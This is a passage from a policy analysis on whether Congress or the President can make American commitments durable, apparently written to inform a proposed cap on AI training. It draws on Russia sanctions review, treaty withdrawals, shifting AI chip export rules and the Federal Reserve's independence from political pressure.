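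According to the U.S. Code's *Congressional review of certain actions relating to sanctions*, Section 216 of the act applies when the President plans to end a covered sanction, waive it for a particular person, or issue a license that "significantly alters" American policy toward Russia. A license permits business that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. The section also covers the return of two Russian diplomatic properties, in Maryland and New York, that Obama had closed.

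Before taking any of these steps, the President must report the plan and his reasons to Congress and state whether he intends a significant change in policy. Congress then has 30 days to review it, with the same summer extension and extra waiting periods as in the Iran law. Only the party leaders in each house, or a senator whom a Senate leader chooses, can introduce the resolution. Because those leaders include the minority leader in each house, the President's party cannot prevent a challenge simply by refusing to introduce one.

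Trump signed the act but called it "seriously flawed." In his signing statement, he argued that parts of section 216 conflicted with *Chadha*, because a vote of both houses could extend the waiting period even though no resolution had yet become law. He said he expected to respect the waiting periods anyway. His argument has some force, and Congress could avoid the dispute in an AI law by setting one longer period that did not depend on how it voted.

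### The Rusal vote

The only sanctions relief that both houses have voted on under section 216 concerned Rusal, the largest aluminum producer outside China. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire, and companies he controlled, including Rusal. Aluminum prices jumped and European manufacturers warned of shortages, so the Treasury repeatedly issued licenses that delayed the sanctions' full effect.

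In December the Treasury told Congress that it would remove Rusal and two related companies from the sanctions list in 30 days. Deripaska had agreed to cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70% to below 45% and to give up control. He would remain under sanctions himself.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, introduced a resolution of disapproval. On January 16, 2019, 57 senators, including 11 Republicans, voted to end debate on it, and 42 voted against. The next day, the House voted to disapprove by 362 to 53. More than four-fifths of the voting members across both houses had opposed the President, but the Treasury lifted the sanctions ten days later.

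The House vote somewhat overstates the opposition, because Republicans knew by then that the resolution had failed and could support it without stopping Trump. With 57 votes in the Senate, the resolution was three short of ending the filibuster and ten short of overriding a veto.

The review did force the Treasury to defend detailed terms in public, and it may have made those terms stricter, though nobody can observe what the Treasury would have accepted without it. The delisting was also defensible, because keeping the sanctions after Deripaska gave up control would have given the next company in Rusal's position less reason to comply.

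### Sanctions imposed after the law

Most American sanctions on Russia now fall outside the review required by section 216, which covers sanctions under CAATSA, under the orders that CAATSA wrote into law and under two acts of 2014. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration relied mainly on a 2021 executive order, which Congress had not added to that list. In its summary of the *No Oil Profits for Enemies (NOPE) Act*, a bill to close this gap, Senator Gallego's office counts thousands of sanctions imposed since the invasion that the review does not cover.

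The Trump administration used this freedom in 2026. After war with Iran disrupted energy markets, it issued 30-day waivers that let countries buy sanctioned Russian oil already in transit, according to Mint's *Trump-Putin diesel deal* (2026). In October Trump announced an agreement with Vladimir Putin to bring Russian diesel to world markets, which he said would lower record fuel prices. *General License No. 135* (2026), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, allows the trade, including imports into the United States, until April 7, 2027.

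The license also suspends older rules that carry out some of the orders Congress wrote into law in 2017. Section 216 could therefore apply to part of the license, if a six-month license for one fuel "significantly alters" American policy. But the President makes that judgment first, and he has a strong incentive to call the license routine. Irtafax's *У Конгресі закликали Трампа виконати закон про санкції проти рф* (2026) reported that 22 House members from both parties urged him to revoke it, but their letter had no legal force.

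The NOPE Act, which Democrat Ruben Gallego and Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate, would extend section 216 to sanctions under the 2021 emergency. It would also require a review of nearly any action that eased sanctions on Russian energy, whether or not the President called it significant. The requirement would last until the Secretary of State certified that Russia had ended the war and credibly committed to a just peace that compensated Ukraine. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *No Oil Profits for Enemies Act of 2026* (2026), would let the President skip the wait to protect a ship's crew, make emergency repairs or relieve urgent economic harm in another country, but not because of high fuel prices in the United States.

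On June 4, 2026, the House passed a broader bill, the *Ukraine Support Act* (H.R. 2913), which would apply a similar review to sanctions, export controls and duties under nine executive orders and under the bill itself. It would also forbid either house to stop the review period from running. House Republicans had used that tactic in March 2025, when they declared that the remaining days of the year's session would not count as calendar days under the law for ending certain national emergencies. This prevented opponents of Trump's tariffs from forcing a vote.

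The ban might not hold, because CAATSA itself recognizes that either house may change the section 216 procedures "at any time," and the same would be true of the new bill. Both new bills would keep the disapproval rule. Neither appears to have become law, and both will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them by then.

### The sanctions law that Trump signed and waived

Another bill did become law in 2026, but it gave the President a much easier way to escape its requirements. Senators introduced it on July 14, three days after the death of Lindsey Graham, the Republican who had championed it (Raufoglu, 2026, *US Senate Unveils Revised Russia Sanctions Bill*). The version introduced that month, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), provided that existing sanctions under the 2021 emergency would "remain in effect." It would also have required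 many new sanctions, with separate rules for ending and waiving them.

The bill would have let the President end a sanction on a Russian company only if he certified that Russia had stopped fighting and signed a peace agreement that Ukraine accepted. Congress would then have had 30 days to object, and a resolution of disapproval would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. The President could have waived the same sanction just by certifying that the waiver was in the national interest and sending Congress a report. The bill set no time limit on waivers and left the Treasury free to issue new general licenses. A President who wanted to relieve Russia would therefore have had little reason to end a sanction formally.

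The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 11 on August 7, after adding sanctions on Iran at Trump's request, according to CBS News' *Senate passes long-stalled Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham* (2026). The House followed on September 16 by 262 to 159 (Anews' *US House passes Russia sanctions bill* (2026)), and Trump signed it two days later. The final law kept the national-interest waiver.

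On October 16, two days before the new measures were due to begin, Trump waived nearly all of them. The waiver had no expiration date, and the White House had not publicly explained its reasons in detail (Raufoglu, *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*, 2026). The order stays in force until Trump or his officials decide that "further action is appropriate" (Geo News, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, 2026).

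This outcome is weak evidence that Congress cannot bind a President, because the bill's sponsors had not really tried to. Graham described the bill in November 2025 as a way to give Trump "more flexibility and power" over Putin (Interfax-Ukraine's *Graham* (2025)). Earlier versions stalled partly because the White House resisted them, and the bill moved only after Graham and the White House reached a deal.

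The sponsors may have had little choice. The Senate had enough votes to override a veto, but the House was 28 short of the 290 votes it needed. Some Democrats disliked the bill because it gave Trump new tariff powers. A version without those powers might have passed by a wider margin, but it would also have given Trump less reason to sign.

The waiver also had a plausible public purpose, since the law threatened tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas, and analysts told reporters that the new measures could push up oil prices. Congressional elections were weeks away. A "national interest" test cannot separate these motives because the President decides what the national interest is. If Congress put the same waiver in an AI cap, Beijing could trust the cap little more than it could trust an executive order.

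### Jackson-Vanik and a restriction that outlived its purpose

A stricter law can fail in the opposite way, by leading the other government to reject a deal. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union demanded large payments from educated citizens who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wrote an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 that denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. A President could waive the amendment each year or report that a country met its emigration requirement. The Soviet Union responded by rejecting a trade agreement with the United States.

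After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians could generally emigrate freely. Bill Clinton found Russia in full compliance with the law in 1994, and later Presidents kept confirming this. Russian goods faced normal tariffs, but only Congress could remove Russia from the law permanently. It did so in December 2012, 18 years after Clinton's finding.

Members of Congress had begun using the restriction in disputes over chicken exports and human rights. They removed it only after Russia joined the World Trade Organization, when American exporters stood to miss some of the benefits of Russian membership. The repeal bill also imposed new sanctions on Russian officials whom Congress linked to the death of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who exposed fraud. It passed the House 365–43 and the Senate 92–4, so the delay did not reflect lasting opposition from a majority.

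The practical harm was small because Presidents could keep tariffs normal in the meantime. An AI cap without similar relief could do much more damage if the evidence changed and Congress did not act. The history also matters to a rival that expects something in return for cooperating. If the United States promised to relax its chip export controls once China accepted inspections, Beijing could point out that Russia waited 18 years for Congress to recognize that it had met an American condition.

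### The TikTok law and a President who did not enforce it

The review laws all depend on a President announcing that he wants to remove a restriction. In 2025 Trump left a restriction in place but did not enforce it. An April 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Violators faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The President could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there were binding agreements for a sale.

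The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later Trump returned to office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He did not make the certification the law required for a delay. He then repeatedly extended the pause, which lasted about a year. In January 2026 a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

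The law still affected what companies did. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores when the ban began and did not restore it until mid-February, after the Attorney General had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. They had good reason to hesitate, because the government usually has five years to sue for civil penalties and a later Attorney General might not honor the assurance. The threat of a ban probably also helped bring about the partial sale, although Trump's critics doubted that the new arrangement met the law's terms.

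But few people could have made Trump enforce the TikTok law. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In 2023 it ruled that Texas and Louisiana had no right to sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants. Congress had passed the TikTok law with large bipartisan majorities, but it made no serious attempt to compel enforcement.

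A similar pause could make an AI cap ineffective much faster, because a lab that exceeded the cap during a 75-day pause would still have the trained model when enforcement resumed. Apple and Google, by contrast, could restore an app to their stores or remove it again within days.

### What a review clause could do for an AI cap

To make it hard for a hostile President to loosen the cap, Congress would have to require a joint resolution of approval first. It could keep some flexibility for emergencies by letting him tighten the cap immediately. A short waiver for genuine mistakes could expire after perhaps 30 days unless Congress approved an extension. The clause should also cover any limit that later replaced the cap, because the similar protection for Russia sanctions covered only a list that became outdated. Congress faces the same choice between requiring approval and allowing disapproval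 in bills that would give it a say over AI chip exports.

A disapproval procedure would still give a rival some warning, which helps if the rival has time to resume its own work. Thirty or 60 days might be enough if China had only paused its training runs, but would be far too short if it had dismantled data centers. Congress could base the waiting period on an estimate of how long the other side would need to recover, which is a better guide than the congressional recess schedule.

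A review clause would not help if a President ignored violations. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing state attorneys general to sue labs that exceeded the cap, though a court would first have to accept that the state had suffered a concrete injury. Congress could also give the government ten years to seek penalties. A lab that relied on one President's promise not to enforce the cap could then still face penalties under the winners of at least the next two presidential elections.

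## The record of reversals when a commitment rests on the President alone

A review clause can protect only what Congress has written into law. Presidents make most American agreements with other countries without sending them to the Senate as treaties, and much of federal AI policy since 2023 has rested on executive orders and agency rules. There are enough past cases to show how quickly a President abandons such commitments and what happens when Congress tries to stop him.

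### The Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Obama joined without asking the Senate because he considered it an executive agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, his administration never said publicly which powers it relied on. It could have cited the 1992 UN climate convention, statutes such as the Clean Air Act, or the President's own constitutional powers. None of these appears to limit a President's power to leave, and lawyers generally accept that a President who can make an agreement alone can end it alone.

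| Step | Decision | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama joins | September 3, 2016 | November 4, 2016 |
| Trump leaves | June 1, 2017 | November 4, 2020 |
| Biden rejoins | January 20, 2021 | February 19, 2021 |
| Trump leaves again | January 20, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
| Trump leaves the 1992 convention | January 7, 2026 | February 27, 2027 |

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took 41 months because the agreement requires a country to belong for three years before giving notice, and then to wait another year. As a result, the United States was out for only 107 days before Biden took it back in. By 2025 the three years had passed, so the second exit took just over 12 months. Gettysburg Connection's *U.S. formally exits Paris Climate Agreement for second time* (2026) notes that no other country has left twice.

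The Paris Agreement's long withdrawal process kept the United States a member but did not make it comply. When Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017, he said the country would stop carrying out the agreement that day. A long notice period in an AI pact would likewise warn Beijing, but labs would keep to a cap during those months only if American law still required it.

Trump could have left the Paris Agreement faster in 2017 by quitting the 1992 convention, because a country that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement. He gave notice of leaving the convention in his second term. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records the American notice on February 27, 2026, so the United States remains a party to the convention until February 2027.

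This exit may be harder to reverse than the earlier ones. Obama and Biden used the convention to justify joining the Paris Agreement without the Senate, according to the Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), and only parties to the convention may join the agreement. A later President would therefore have to rejoin the convention first, perhaps by relying on the Senate's 1992 vote. Lawyers at a July 2026 workshop disagreed on whether this would work, according to Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Some cautioned that the usual precedents involve organizations that Congress had separately authorized the President to join. If they are right, a later President would need the votes of 67 senators to rejoin a convention that an earlier one could leave without the Senate.

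Other governments plan around the American electoral calendar. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that when the UN climate summit opened in Turkey in November 2026 without an American delegation, some participants were looking ahead to a possible American return after the 2028 election.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal with Iran had an even weaker legal form. Nobody signed it, and its text describes "voluntary measures" rather than obligations. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon. The United States agreed to lift sanctions that penalized foreign companies for doing business with Iran.

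Iran first had to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad and fill the core of a reactor with concrete, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the work. On January 16, 2016, Obama revoked all or part of five executive orders and waived the sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute. The waivers lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the law, so the deal would collapse unless a President kept renewing them.

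Trump renewed them in July 2017 and January 2018. On May 8, 2018, he left the deal and began restoring the sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected mainly to the terms, because some limits would expire within 10 to 15 years and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the militias Iran supported.

The 2015 review law let Congress block sanctions relief before it began, but gave Congress no special procedure for stopping a President from ending that relief. The law also required the President to certify regularly that Iran was complying. If he did not, Congress could use a fast procedure to restore sanctions. Members who wanted to stay in the deal would have had to pass a new statute and override a veto.

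The imbalance exists because Congress wrote the law out of distrust for Obama's negotiations. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for Chinese restraint on AI, Congress could instead make the relief permanent unless both houses voted to end it. That would reassure Beijing, but it would slow the American response if China cheated. A compromise might let the President suspend the relief for 60 days on evidence of a violation, then require a vote in Congress.

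Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after Trump left the nuclear deal. It enriched uranium past the 3.67% limit in July 2019, to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. B1TV's *Raport secret* reports that Iran had 182.3 kg of 60% uranium by late October 2024, and that by the IAEA's yardstick about 42 kg is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further. By June 2025 the stockpile had reached about 440 kg, enough for ten bombs by that measure.

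Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later President would leave it again, and American officials said they had no legal way to give one. The talks failed for other reasons too, including a dispute over an IAEA investigation. But the demand is good evidence that a government that has seen one reversal will ask whether it could happen again.

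In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran shut inspectors out of them. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared that the nuclear deal's limits no longer applied. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on February 26, 2026, but did not reach an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

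The heavy fighting wound down in April, but talks on new nuclear limits have not begun. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency still could not say where the highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), and Trump suggested he did not need a deal to end the war.

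The exit in 2018 is only partly to blame for all this, since Iran chose to enrich to 60%, well beyond what power reactors need. Nobody can know whether the deal would have lasted under a different President. Still, Iran gave up most of its uranium and got a little over two years of sanctions relief in return. It rebuilt its stockpile because it had kept the knowledge and equipment to enrich more. A rival considering an AI deal could well decide to offer only concessions it can take back, such as pausing its data centers rather than dismantling them.

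### Laws against leaving a treaty

Congress has twice tried to restrain a President before he left a treaty. The first time, in 2019, it required the President to notify it at least 120 days before telling the other members of the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights that the United States would leave. In May 2020 Trump told them without waiting the 120 days.

The Justice Department defended the President in a legal opinion, calling the decision to leave a treaty "quintessentially executive" and the notice requirement unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), this seems to have been the first time the executive branch claimed that Congress could not limit the President's power to withdraw at all. Earlier administrations had said only that a President could withdraw if Congress had not forbidden it.

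The historical record gives this claim little support. Presidents in the nineteenth century usually ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate, and sometimes on their instructions. William McKinley's administration acted alone in 1899 when it ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland, but unilateral exits became common only under Franklin Roosevelt. Congress rarely objected to these exits, so they are weak evidence of what happens when it does object.

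Members of Congress criticized Trump's decision to leave the Open Skies Treaty, but Congress took no formal action. The United States left in November 2020. Biden chose not to rejoin, and Russia left in 2021. Even if a court had later ruled that Trump broke the law, it could not have restored the treaty as it had been.

The second attempt is the NATO law of December 2023, whose lead sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator. It forbids leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, bars spending money on such an exit, and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees.

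In April 2026 Trump, angry that European allies had not helped him reopen the Strait of Hormuz, said that American membership in NATO was "beyond reconsideration." Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, answered that Congress would not allow an exit, according to Military Times' *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Rubio, by then Secretary of State, said Washington would have to reexamine its relations with NATO. Trump did not give the formal notice that starts the treaty's one-year withdrawal period. The law, on which no court has ruled, may have discouraged him, but so may the Republicans who support NATO.

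If he had given notice, his lawyers would probably have cited *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Taiwan treaty case that the Supreme Court dismissed without deciding who was right. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Court ruled without hearing oral argument and Congress had passed no law against ending the treaty. Justice Powell, whose vote decided the outcome, wrote that the Court would have had a duty to settle the question if Congress had formally challenged the President. In 2012 the Court allowed a lawsuit over the law on Jerusalem passports to proceed, because courts routinely judge whether a statute is constitutional.

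Finding someone who can sue may be harder. A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury. In 2002, 32 House members sued over George W. Bush's exit from a missile defense treaty, and a judge dismissed the case partly because they had no such injury. An early Senate version of the NATO law would have created a way to authorize lawsuits on behalf of either house. Negotiators removed that mechanism, and participants in the Brookings workshop recalled that keeping it would have meant losing the whole provision.

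The workshop identified a few other possible plaintiffs. NATO directly employs perhaps fewer than 100 Americans, whose jobs depend on American membership. Defense contractors with NATO agreements would lose money if the United States left, but most would be reluctant to sue an administration that also buys from them. In an AI law, Congress could avoid having to find a plaintiff by authorizing each house in advance to sue over an unlawful exit.

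Even a victory in court might achieve little for NATO, because the treaty requires few specific actions. A President could obey the ruling but leave posts empty and block joint exercises. One participant reported that European governments worry more about this than about a formal exit. A training cap is easier to enforce because it specifies exactly what companies may not do.

Some members of Congress want stronger protection for US membership in NATO. The NATO Shield Act, a bipartisan House bill from September 2026, would cancel any step toward leaving after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*). Because leaving would require Congress's approval, opponents could block it without overriding a veto. But the bill would face the same constitutional objection as the 2023 law.

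### AI policy since 2023

American AI policy has changed faster than American climate policy. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It gave 18 close allies easier access and capped how many chips most other countries could buy. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Just before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).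 The administration formally repealed the rule 18 months later.

An agency usually needs months to repeal a rule, but it can stop enforcing one in a day. The diffusion rule remained on the books for 22 months but never restricted a sale. Opponents could have done little in court, because export rules are exempt from most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China has changed within a single presidency. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the limits Biden's officials set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it needed a license to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

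In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. By May 11, 2026, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

Another rule, the "affiliates rule," was in force for only six weeks. From September 29, 2025, it extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on American blacklists. After trade talks with China, the Commerce Department suspended it for a year from November 10, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes.

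The newest rule covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a license.

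This rule reverses the Commerce Department's interpretation of its powers. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had also supported a bill to expand its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient. It now claims that its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023, an argument that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive. A later administration could return to the old interpretation and cite the department's earlier advice.

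| Policy | Began | Abandoned | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | October 2023 | January 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| Diffusion rule | January 2025 | May 2025; repealed November 2026 | 4 months, or 22 until repeal |
| License requirement used to stop H20 sales | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended November 2025 | About 1.5 months |
| Ban on selling China chips as powerful as the H200 | October 2022 | Partly, December 2025 | 38 months |
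| Permission to sell the H200 to China | December 2025 | Nvidia halted shipments in 2026 | About 12 months so far |
| Rented computing rule | November 2026 | In force | Under 1 month so far |

The reversals of Biden's order, the diffusion rule and the ban on chips as powerful as the H200 followed a change of party. But Trump's administration also reversed its own course on the H20 and the affiliates rule within one term. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to restrain its AI development, an executive order could fail only at an election, and had a 60% chance of surviving one. If the President who signed it also had a 10% chance each year of abandoning it, its chance of surviving four years and an election would fall to about 39%, further below the 62.5% the rival needed.

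The chip record is imperfect evidence about promises to China, because most of these policies were restrictions on China that Washington had never promised to keep or lift. Trump may also have valued them partly as things to trade away. The record is more direct evidence of the risk to American companies, since Nvidia built a product around one set of rules and lost billions when they changed. A lab deciding whether to cancel a data center because of a presidential cap would face the same kind of risk.

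### Whether voters wanted the reversals

One can defend these reversals as democratic. Trump campaigned against both the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal in 2016, and he won. If Obama had been able to bind him, a former President would have kept deciding questions that still divided the country. Obama probably avoided the Senate because he could not have won two-thirds of it for either agreement. The opposition that kept the agreements out of the Senate later helped to end them, so it is hard to tell how much of their weakness came from their legal form.

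This defense is reasonable for the Paris Agreement but works less well elsewhere. Voters choose a President for many reasons, and a CNN poll in May 2018 found that 63% of Americans wanted to stay in the Iran deal. Trump restricted the H20 and then allowed it with no election in between. The Senate unanimously approved the climate convention in 1992, and a President still left it without a vote.

Some presidential policies survive a change of party. Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump's officials kept these controls when they dropped the diffusion rule. The controls have now lasted about 50 months, although the H200 decision opened a large exception. Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and later Presidents of both parties kept the ban, though they interpreted it narrowly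 enough to allow the killing of an Iranian general in 2020.

In both cases the policy lasted because later Presidents found it useful or saw little to gain from ending it. A rival could therefore learn more from the opposition party's view of an AI cap than from the wording of the President's order. If both parties firmly supported the cap, a statute would be easier to pass but would add less. A statute would add most if a later President only mildly disliked the cap, or supported it but was tempted to trade it for something else.

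The democratic defense of reversals is a good reason for Americans to be careful about what they put beyond a President's reach. But it does not help a foreign government that has already dismantled its data centers, because that government loses just as much whether or not American voters wanted the reversal.

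## The record of the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve is probably the best American example of an agency that a President cannot simply redirect. It sets short-term interest rates, which Presidents usually want lower than its officials do, especially before an election. Since 2025 Donald Trump has attacked it in public more persistently than any earlier President, but by early December 2026 he had not gained control of it.

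### What protects it

Seven governors lead the Federal Reserve. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A President who filled only expired terms would need about eight years to appoint a majority, though governors often leave early. The President also picks the chair for a four-year term.

The Federal Reserve covers its costs mainly with interest on the bonds it owns, and it sends any surplus to the Treasury. Congress does not vote on the Fed's budget each year, so nobody can threaten to cut it in the next spending bill. In 2023 the Fed lost about $114 billion because it was paying banks more interest than it earned. It kept operating without asking Congress for money because it can create the dollars it spends.

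The seven governors share decisions on interest rates with the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. The rate-setting committee has 12 votes, with one for each governor, one for the president of the New York bank and four that rotate among the other bank presidents. Each regional bank's directors choose its president, subject to the governors' approval, and the White House has no part in the choice. The governors can also remove a bank president or refuse to reappoint one. Four governors loyal to the White House would be a majority of the board, so they could control more than their own four votes.

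A 1977 law directs the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Congress defined none of these terms, and the Fed's rate-setting committee chose its 2% inflation goal in 2012. The law sets the goals but lets the committee choose the means, so it can act quickly. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, it cut rates by 1.5 percentage points in under two weeks. A statutory cap on AI training runs would instead specify the means without clearly defining the goal.

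Interference also makes government borrowing more expensive. If investors expect a President to force interest rates down, they expect more inflation and demand higher interest on government bonds. On April 21, 2025, after Trump had attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, for days, American share prices fell by more than 2% and the dollar weakened, though investors were also worried about tariffs. The next day, Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell.

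### Independence in steps

Congress built these protections gradually. When it created the Federal Reserve in 1913, it put two of the President's officials on the board, including the Treasury Secretary as chair. In 1935 Congress removed both, gave the governors 14-year terms and set up the rate-setting committee in its present form.

The new protections did not immediately produce an independent policy. From 1942 the Federal Reserve held down interest rates on government debt to help pay for the war, and Harry Truman wanted it to continue after the war ended. In January 1951, with the Korean War pushing up prices, he called the whole committee to the White House and then announced that it had agreed to keep rates down. Marriner Eccles, a governor and former chair, gave reporters the committee's record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. That March the Treasury and the Federal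 Reserve reached an accord that freed the committee to raise rates.

Congress passed no law to bring this about. Truman then appointed William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated the accord for the Treasury, as chair. Martin also proved independent, and Truman reportedly called him a traitor years later. The Federal Reserve took 38 years to reach this point, whereas an AI commission that enforced a deal with China would need to be credible almost from the start.

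### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon blamed tight money for his narrow defeat in 1960 and wanted a boom before he ran for reelection in 1972. He chose Arthur Burns, an economist who had long advised him, to chair the Federal Reserve from early 1970. Before Burns took office, Nixon joked with him about "the myth of the autonomous Fed."

Burton Abrams's *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006) uses White House recordings to reconstruct Nixon's dealings with Burns, the Fed chairman. In late 1971, Nixon repeatedly urged Burns to expand the money supply, and Burns reported back to him on rate cuts. Nixon's aides had also planted a false story that Burns wanted a large pay raise while urging restraint on others. They let reporters hear that Nixon might ask Congress to enlarge the Fed's board, which would have let him appoint more governors.

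The rate at which banks lend to each other fell from above 5% in October 1971 to about 3.3% in February 1972. Nixon won 49 states that November. By the end of 1974 inflation had passed 12%.

The recordings are better evidence of the pressure than of its effect. Burns thought that powerful unions were driving inflation and that wage and price controls could contain it, so he might have cut rates without the pressure. An oil embargo also raised prices from late 1973. Still, Nixon never tried to fire Burns and the law did not change, so Burns may be an example of what Lohmann's model predicts, an official who gives way before anyone overrides him. The public did not hear the recordings until long afterward.

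### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025, Trump moved to fire Lisa Cook, a governor whom Joe Biden had appointed. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator Trump had appointed, had accused her of naming two homes as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the board. According to CBS News' *Judge grapples with Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook as Fed governor*, her lawyer said Trump called for her to resign only 30 minutes after Pulte published the allegation. Cook denies fraud, and prosecutors have not charged her. No president had tried to remove a governor before. *Trump v. Cook* left her in office while her lawsuit continued.

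Her seat matters because Trump wants a majority of the board. In November 2025 he had three appointees on it, not counting Powell, according to Newsmax's *Fed's Lisa Cook Pledges to Keep Serving the Public* (2025). One of them was Stephen Miran, who had taken leave from his job as a White House economist to fill a vacancy. Miran dissented in favor of lower rates at every meeting, but he had only one vote.

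### The Powell inquiry and Warsh's appointment

In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Federal Reserve had received grand jury subpoenas from prosecutors investigating his Senate testimony about a $2.5 billion renovation of its buildings. Judge James Boasberg blocked the subpoenas in March, after counting at least 100 statements in which Trump or his deputies had attacked Powell or pressed him to cut rates. Boasberg found "no evidence whatsoever that Powell committed any crime other than displeasing the President," according to CBS News' *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve*. WSOC-TV's *Judge quashes subpoenas in Justice Department's investigation of Fed chair Jerome Powell* reported that Boasberg had offered to look at further evidence privately, but the government declined.

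Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, did as much as the judge to end the inquiry. He refused to support any Fed nominee until prosecutors dropped it. With Democrats opposed, his vote was enough to hold up Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell. Tillis was not running for reelection, so Trump had little to threaten him with. Prosecutors closed the case in April, and the Senate confirmed Warsh as chair on May 13 by 54 votes to 45, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed chair* (2026).

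Departing chairs usually leave the board, but Powell stayed on as a governor to protect the board from political pressure, according to Texas Public Radio's *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as next chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026). His term as governor runs until January 2028. Warsh therefore took Miran's seat, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed governor*. Trump got a new chair but still had only three appointees on the board. If Powell had left, Trump could have nominated a fourth.

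### The September rate rise

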